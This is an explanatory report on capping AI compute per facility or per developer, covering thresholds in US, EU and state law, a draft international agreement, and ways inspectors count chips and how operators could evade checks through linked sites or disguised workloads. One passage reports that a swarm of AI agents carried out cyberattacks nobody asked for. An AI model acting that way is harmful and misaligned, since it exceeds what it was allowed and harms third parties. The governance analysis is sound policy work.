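# Compute limits on AI: per facility or per developer, and whether offsets count

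## What a compute limit is and whom it can bind

A compute limit is a rule that caps the computing power someone may use to develop or run artificial intelligence. This computing power, or "compute", means both the specialised chips in data centres and the arithmetic those chips perform. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why a government that wants to slow or steer AI might target compute first. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. Large clusters of chips draw a great deal of power, which makes them easier to detect. A state can deny a given user access to chips, the chips' output is simple to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps of their manufacture. Sastry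 and colleagues also identified weaknesses in this approach. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some narrow but dangerous models need little compute.

A compute limit needs more than a figure such as 100,000 chips. It must also specify what it counts and whose compute it adds together. Depending on those choices, the same figure can leave an industry unaffected or halve its largest company's compute.

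### Stock, rate and total

Regulators can measure compute as a stock, a rate or a total. The stock is the number of chips someone holds. The rate is the number of operations those chips can perform each second. The total is the number of operations they perform over a whole job, such as training one model. Chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are a rougher measure of this total.

Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Totals are measured in FLOP and rates in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. People often confuse the two, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows the difference with a calculation. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has a rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that rate all week performs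 about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run.

Chips of different generations differ several-fold in speed, so the number of chips in a fleet is a poor measure of its computing power. The H100-equivalent corrects for this by expressing a chip's performance as a number of Nvidia H100s. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes an A100 worth roughly a third of one. US export rules use a different score, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and an H100 about 15,800. Because of the multiplication, a chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same TPP. Both units measure what a fleet could do at its peak, not how its owner used it.

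A limit's effect depends on what it measures. A limit on the number of chips, or on the rate at which they compute, slows a developer down but still allows any total given enough time, since 100,000 chips do in 180 days what 200,000 do in 90. A limit on the total computation for one training run applies however long the run takes, but it doesn't restrict the number of runs.

Some 2026 proposals cap a share of compute instead of an amount. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let each AI company use at most a set percentage of its compute for capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. They do not think a year is enough, and want the time used to put a more durable regime in place.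 Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubles its compute may also double the amount it uses for capabilities research.

### Limits and thresholds

A limit, or cap, is a quantity that nobody under the rule may exceed, while a threshold is a quantity above which duties begin. Writers often confuse the two, and the best-known laws that mention compute contain thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. A provider that does all this may then train a model ten times as large. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 placed reporting duties on developers at 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

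Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tracks capability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also call it a crude proxy for risk. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, though they allow for precautionary measures that a regulator can later lift.

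A compute limit relies more heavily on the same crude measure, since it forbids activity based on the number alone. Its advocates answer that they want to slow a whole field, and for that purpose the amount of compute going into research matters more than the danger of any single model. About a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes that each company devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. The group calls such quotas an imperfect proxy and would prefer a ceiling on assessed risk if competent assessors existed. It defends compute quotas on the grounds that they are quantitative and verifiable, and that a government would find it harder to turn them against one company it dislikes.

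### The possible bearers

The bearer of a limit is the thing whose compute counts toward it. There are four main candidates, and an official would need different facts to check compliance for each.

A facility is a data centre, or a set of chips that the rule treats as one site. A limit per facility is attractive because inspectors can count the chips in a building without knowing who rents them. But a facility's boundary isn't always the building. Sastry and colleagues define a "cluster" as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. One mechanism they list would enforce compute caps through physical limits on the links between chips.

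A limit on a training run, or on the resulting model, applies wherever the training takes place, but it is hard to define where training begins and ends. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the large initial run ("pre-training"), the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also note that outside companies often fine-tune the same model many times. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward after pre-training, so a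 limit on pre-training alone would now miss more of the compute used than it would have then.

A per-developer limit counts all the compute one company uses, on chips it owns or rents, plus that of any affiliates the legal definition includes. The AI Futures Project and Larsen and Dean both chose this approach. It applies the limit to the organization that decides what to train, but checking compliance takes more than counting chips. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the access of a privileged employee, so they could check that the compute a company reports as serving customers is actually used for that.

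A limit can also apply to a whole country. In January 2025 the US government drafted a rule on the spread of AI chips that set national totals, measured in TPP, for much of the world. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A national total doesn't specify how much each company in the country may use, so someone still has to divide it.

Each choice of bearer also decides what counts as inside the limit and what counts as outside it, and three devices work across that line:

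- Netting sets an increase at one site against a decrease at another site of the same owner.
- Allowance trading lets a company that is over its limit buy the unused right of a company that is under its own.
- An offset is a credit for a reduction made outside the limit, which the buyer uses in place of a reduction of its own.

### Why the choice became practical in 2026

Until 2026 these were mostly questions for researchers. On 28 July of that year, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Fortune (2026). They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The blogger thezvi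 reproduces the core of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown or specify what it should restrict.

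Six weeks later the head of Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, in the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, including "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and then agreements with authoritarian governments. He ruled out a halt to training. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that the coordination among companies could extend to the amount of training compute, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined his call the same day.

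Amodei fairly clearly wants limits to bind companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as saying that the most effective method is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to set standards among themselves while legislation was pending. Holland & Knight see a serious obstacle to this, because US courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as a restriction of output. If the agreement has no other purpose, a good safety reason is unlikely to save it. The government would therefore probably need to impose a compute limit on American companies, or at least protect it from antitrust law.

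No law in force appears to cap a developer's total compute as of 30 November 2026. The evidence for this is indirect, and a thorough search of statutes could still turn up an exception. In a 4 September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to pace development together, and described such coordination as likely the only mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe. They would be unlikely to write this if their own statutes already capped compute. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes current practice as letting the companies race ahead and trusting them to brake. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", with speed limits among its five principles.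 Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out.

### A worked example with two developers

Suppose developer A runs 200,000 H100-equivalents at three sites: 100,000 at the first, 60,000 at the second and 40,000 at the third, which it rents. Developer B runs 70,000 at a single site. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. This assumed rate is only about 40% of an H100's peak because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

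Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. 100,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 200,000 chips about 6.2 × 10²⁶. At this rate, A's largest site passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days.

| | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | In use under a limit of 100,000 per facility | In use under a limit of 100,000 per developer |
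|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first site | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | A decides |
| A, second site | 60,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 60,000 | A decides |
| A, third site (rented) | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | A decides |
| A, all sites | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| A and B | 270,000 | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 270,000 | 170,000 |

A limit of 100,000 chips per facility changes nothing, because no site exceeds it, and all 270,000 chips stay in use. A limit of 100,000 per developer forces A to cut its chips by half, at whichever sites it chooses, while B is still 30,000 chips under the limit. A would want to buy that unused allowance if the rule let it, and otherwise might look for an offset.

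The American Conservative objects that pacing would protect large incumbents from newcomers. That is plausible for audits and paperwork, which burden small firms more. A fixed ceiling on chips has the opposite effect, because it binds A and leaves B room to grow. A percentage cap favors neither. At Larsen and Dean's 15%, A would keep 30,000 chips for capabilities research and B would keep 10,500, the same ratio as before.

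The number of chips A uses does not alone determine the size of its largest training run. Under the per-developer limit, A can put at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one 90-day run. Under the per-facility limit, the maximum is the same if A has to keep each run inside one building, and twice as high if A can link its three sites well enough to train one model across all of them.

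## Limits on a facility

To enforce a limit on a facility, an official has to decide which chips make up one site, count them, convert the count into a common unit, compare it with the limit, and send inspectors to confirm the result. Two texts define a site precisely enough to use: a US executive order that called only for reports, and a draft international agreement that, by its own account, does not yet have political support.

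### Defining the site

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, covered computing clusters as well as models. Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster fell under the order if it met three conditions:

- Its machines sat together in a single data centre.
- A network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", so that two machines counted as connected if both had links to a third.
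- Its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The order did not limit the cluster's size, and its definition of such a cluster applied only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote another.

Even with this careful wording, the size of the cluster can vary by a factor of two, depending on the number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic, where each chip is twice as fast. The clause didn't specify which format to use, or whether several buildings on one campus count as one data centre or several.

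The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips count as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and are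 about what a well-funded university lab has.

The executive order's conditions all had to hold at once, whereas any one of MIRI's network conditions is enough. Two data centres with a fast cable between them were two clusters under the order and would be one under the draft. (The US remote-access rule, covered in a later section, has its own treatment of linked facilities.)

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every covered cluster into facilities declared to an international technical body. These facilities could hold any number of chips, since the limit of sixteen applies only to what anyone keeps outside them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The state would register the type, number, location and network links of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.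 It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and it would count broken ones as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

If there were too many sites to monitor, the technical body could also require a state to gather its chips into fewer sites. But a cap on each site would give inspectors more places to visit, because an owner can comply by spreading the same chips over more buildings.

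### Why the MIRI draft also limits training runs

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ that further trains an existing model. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to report it in advance with all its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

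Registering a site does not stop a large run inside it. On the draft's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, with chips delivering half their peak), 100,000 H100s at a declared site pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so the draft needs a limit on runs as well. But that limit cannot be enforced on chips nobody knows about, so the draft also needs the rule on sites. At the 16-chip line, H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared set just under the line could do a small run but would find a banned one impractical.

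The table extends that calculation to larger sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), and the table scales its power figures from that estimate. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement in the draft agreement.

| H100s at one site | Power draw | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
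|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 130 kW | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 21 kW | 2 years | Challenging |

A thousand chips could exceed the banned total in under two weeks, and it is unclear whether anyone could find them from outside. Scher and colleagues would leave sites of that size to domestic authorities, who can require owners to report, read chip sellers' records, interview technicians and open criminal investigations. International inspectors would oversee the work.

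The threshold also gives less protection over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years, and it would soon cover ordinary consumers' machines. This is one of their arguments for restricting research into better training methods, which they acknowledge is controversial.

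Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reached a similar conclusion after sorting the measures in eight proposed AI agreements by purpose. They found that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes intractable first. Monitoring declared sites stays feasible longer because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point, and so does tracking new chips because so few companies can make them. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which might well cause an agreement to fail before technical limits do.

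### Counting the chips and converting the count

A register of serial numbers gives the best count, provided the owner is honest. Anyone without access to it has to estimate the number from outside. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, does this for large data centres around the world, and its *Methodology* sets out the steps.

Analysts first find a site through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts then use the number of cooling units, and the number and size of their fans, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling capacity, after an allowance for other sources of heat, gives the power available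 to the computers. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment, gives the number of chips. If analysts don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. The method isn't always so accurate. Manufacturers' specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, and Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building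 of that size.

If an estimate of 100,000 chips could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the site could have anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000 chips, and any doubt about the type of chip adds more uncertainty. Remote estimates can therefore identify a site at three times its limit, but they can't settle a dispute over one that is 20% above it.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents is a smaller difficulty. MIRI's draft bases the conversion on 16-bit performance, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit performance because it believes most frontier training now uses that format. The two methods agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. A chip that runs no faster at 8-bit would count for half as much under Epoch AI's method as under MIRI's. A law would have to specify one format and when to revise that choice.

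Limiting a site's electricity would be simpler. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of July 2025, already defines a "data center project" as one with more than 100 MW of new load for AI work, though its purpose is to speed up permits. But newer chips do more with the same power. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, the site had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026 and should have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Its compute per megawatt would rise from about 840 H100-equivalents to about 2,290, so a site under a fixed megawatt limit could nearly triple its compute in two years.

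### What each check misses

Power is the easiest quantity to monitor because utilities already meter it, but a meter reading doesn't show how many chips a site has or what they are used for. Epoch AI found that data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, since chips stand idle or undergo maintenance, so a site that averages 70 MW may have equipment for 88 to 117 MW. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, financial modelling or other heavy computing. The paper found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on power.

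Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI notes that it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

Inspectors could use delivery records to follow each new chip from factory to data centre, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the special memory they need. These records are less useful for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. For somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of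 chips, outsiders knew neither the owner nor the location. Epoch AI has since located many more, and in December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Outsiders have been better at learning who owns the chips than where they are, which weakens the case that facilities are easier to regulate.

Inspectors need closer access to learn what chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, examines devices that would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator had declared. Inspectors could fit some of these network taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and engineers have not yet solved the technical and security problems. Power sensors inside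 the building could test whether the declared jobs account for the electricity used. They also have unsolved problems, and would probably need a separate set of trusted chips to rerun part of the work. Security features built into the chips could eventually give the most detailed view, but would require trusting the chips' suppliers and perhaps replacing insecure chips.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, since neither depends on new technology, but their results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on uses of thousands of chips over several months, but that operators could probably get around the technical layers until research on them advances substantially.

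MIRI's draft would start verification before that research is done, using inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, supported by cameras, sensors and reruns of declared work. If the inspectors can't tell whether a site is complying, the operator has to switch the chips off. Continuous inspection is intrusive, but some private businesses already have it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a regime would work at declared sites, mainly because a shutdown is always available as a last resort.

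### Whose work the site runs

Even a perfect chip count leaves out two facts that matter to a policy of slowing AI. One is who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Elsewhere, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the terms for a particular data centre are often secret. In the example of developers A and B, an inspector at A's third site would count 40,000 chips and see the name of the building's owner, but the count would not link those chips to the 160,000 at A's other two sites.

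A per-facility limit also restricts every use of the chips equally. The same H100s can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. If the aim is to slow capabilities research, the limit stops other work that nobody wanted to restrict, while the owner can give research priority on the remaining compute.

Software can partly separate these uses. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips are. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The classifiers also identify only the kind of work. Compute providers already keep billing records that can show who is paying, but each provider's records cover only its own customers.

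### One training run across several sites

A limit per facility can restrain the largest training run only if runs have to fit inside one facility. For most of AI's recent history they did, and *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains why. A developer gives many groups of chips identical copies of a model and a different portion of the data. After each step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated, and all the copies make the same update before the next step. The exchanges are so large that, without careful design, the chips spend more time waiting than computing. Large-scale training has therefore assumed fast links, uniform chips and a single operator with stable hardware, all of which a single data centre provides.

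Large developers can already work around a per-facility limit. Google trained Gemini 2.5, its leading model of 2025, across connected data centres, according to *FoMoE* (2026), and evidently found any loss of efficiency acceptable. Developers also have commercial reasons to link data centres. Spreading the work over several sites reduces the demand on any one power supply, as *GeoPipe* (2025) explains, and it is often impossible to put enough chips for a very large job in one region.

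Published experiments give more detail, at a much smaller scale. *GeoPipe* used a test system of 64 Huawei Ascend chips spread over three data centres. It reports that slow shared links between cities substantially degrade training, and it describes dedicated high-speed networks as impractical, though this may be less true for a company of Google's size. *HybridEP* (2025) concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. When links were slow, its method ran up to 5.6 times as fast as leading alternatives, and in a simulation with over 1,000 data centres it was up to 1.45 times as fast as the standard method. These figures compare methods under the same poor conditions, so they don't show how much slower the work was than it would have been in one building.

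Other researchers have trained small models over links no faster than a good internet connection. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes using eight A100s (about 2.5 H100-equivalents) to train a model with 800 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 16 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The model trained with compressed exchanges over links of 300 megabits per second predicted text as well as one trained over links more than 300 times faster, after the same number of training steps. This doesn't show that the slow run finished as quickly, but without compression it would have taken over 150 days. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) reports experiments with models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters that combined compression with less frequent exchanges, at what the paper describes as a "modest cost".

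Leading models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, hundreds or thousands of times more than the models in these experiments, so the experiments don't establish that anyone could train a frontier model over ordinary internet links. *FoMoE* points out that even when sites exchange data less often, each site still has to hold much of the model in memory, and each exchange still has to move much of it. The evidence is much stronger for a large company that connects a few big sites of its own, and those are the sites a per-facility limit would mainly be meant to restrain.

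Such a company can also lose much of its chips' output and still gain from linking sites. If developer A links its 200,000 chips across three sites and loses 20% of their output to waiting, it still gets the work of 160,000 chips, or about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, against 3.1 × 10²⁶ at the first site alone. The linked run is larger as long as A loses less than half. With more sites, A could lose a larger share, since ten equal sites together do more than any one of them as long as they lose less than 90%. A limit of 100,000 chips per building therefore does not cap A's largest run at 100,000 chips' worth of compute.

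MIRI's draft already addresses part of this problem by counting chips that work on a job together as one cluster wherever they are, and by restricting research on decentralised training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) widened the definition of a covered cluster to count the chips' memory as well as their speed. The low-bandwidth results also cast doubt on another of the draft's tools. Its technical body could restrict the links between chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. This works only as long as training needs far more bandwidth than running a model does, which Scher and colleagues say is true of 2025 algorithms.

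A law could also treat linked sites as one facility. Officials would then need to know which sites exchange data, how fast and for whose jobs. They couldn't learn this by counting the chips in each building. A's three linked sites would count as one facility with 200,000 chips, twice the limit, so for A the rule would be close to a per-developer limit. But A could comply by cutting the links. Its largest run would then fall back to 100,000 chips, though it could still use all 200,000 for separate jobs and move work freely among its sites.

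## Who counts as the developer

A limit per developer would count all of A's 200,000 chips, however A houses or links them. But it needs a legal definition of "developer". Companies own other companies, rent machines, hire contractors and go into business with rivals. The definition has to specify which of these relationships add compute to a developer's total.

### Where a company ends

The narrowest boundary is the legal entity, a single registered company. Officials can check it against a public register, but A could easily avoid a limit of 100,000 chips per developer by putting each of its three sites into a separate company, since none of the three companies would exceed the limit.

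Three American states have written wider definitions into their laws on frontier AI. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which borrows heavily from the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

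All three laws define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. A's affiliates therefore include its parent, its subsidiaries and its sister companies. But none of the laws defines "control". A majority of the votes would surely qualify, while a 30% stake with a veto over the budget might not.

A rule can also start with the ultimate parent, the company that controls the others and that no other company controls. Export law uses a similar test, as a later section explains. In New York and Illinois, the ultimate parent matters only for disclosure. If a large developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. If the parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50% or more.

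Two independent companies that work together are not affiliates. The New York and Illinois laws still cover some of these companies, because both define "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define "person", so a California court would have to look to the state's general law for a definition.

The laws define a developer as someone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, regardless of who owns the hardware. A company that trains a model on rented chips is therefore its developer. If a company pays a contractor to do the training, the company is a developer because it initiated the training, and the contractor is arguably one too because it trained the model.

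### What the laws count

The three laws measure compute for a model and revenue for a company.

| Legal category | Test | What officials add up | Do affiliates count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Compute used to train one model | No provision for it |
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, such a model | Nothing further | No provision for it |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | Yes |

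A model's compute includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. No law adds one model's compute to another's. Developer A could train ten unrelated models in about 130 days, using 9 × 10²⁵ operations for each and 9 × 10²⁶ in total, without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states.

New York also originally used compute for its company-level test. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Under the revenue test, a new laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

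Developers that cross these thresholds take on duties, but none of the laws limits how much compute anyone may use. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model on release and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. In its analysis of SB 53, the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation in California and at $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

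The New York and Illinois laws come closest to a prohibition. Each bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed an ownership statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

A limit on a developer's total compute would therefore need a new clause. The revenue test already groups a developer "with its affiliates", so drafters could adapt it to count chips or operations instead of dollars.

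### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a company's own characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI, should determine whether a frontier AI law applies to it. They discuss who should have duties and don't propose a cap on compute, but much of their argument is relevant to one.

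One argument is that training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and generally does better the longer it computes. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute that a model uses while answering.

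It is also hard to define what counts as training. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count a run that crashed and restarted, or the computation of a model that keeps learning after its release. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a more efficient model below the threshold if a model above it designed that successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could answer these questions, but that different states might answer them differently and companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article in favour of such thresholds, concedes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but they don't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

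Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't see a better property of models to use instead. A law could refer directly to dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, but researchers still disagree about how to measure it. Such a law would also give companies a reason not to look for this behaviour, because finding it would bring them under the law.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might hire a saboteur, or guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, change little once made, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

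The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US firms at the frontier. They expect legislators to find a firm's spending easier to track than its training methods. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a law could use spending on compute instead.

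The point about definitions matters most for a compute limit. If the limit covers everything a company computes, officials don't have to decide when training ends or which model a failed experiment belonged to. They would face similar questions if the limit covered only capabilities research. The spending test is less useful because a billion dollars of research spending includes salaries and buys more compute as chips improve. To measure compute itself, officials would need something like audited compute disclosures.

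### The case for a compute threshold

Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had taken the opposing view in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy report. They agreed with the report that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are "at present" preferable to thresholds based on the developer. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments as the writers' own opinions.

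Like Heim and Koessler, they valued training compute because it is measurable and tracks capability. They argued that it still tracks capability in models that compute at length before answering, because when two models use the same computation per answer, the one with more training tends to do better. They considered training compute hard to disguise. They expected most developers to know whether they were above the threshold, since models typically differ in compute by a factor of ten or so.

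Arnold and Bernardo accepted that any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. They wanted capability tests alongside the thresholds, and made regular updating a central recommendation. SB 53 does some of this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must also consider whether outsiders could check who falls under them.

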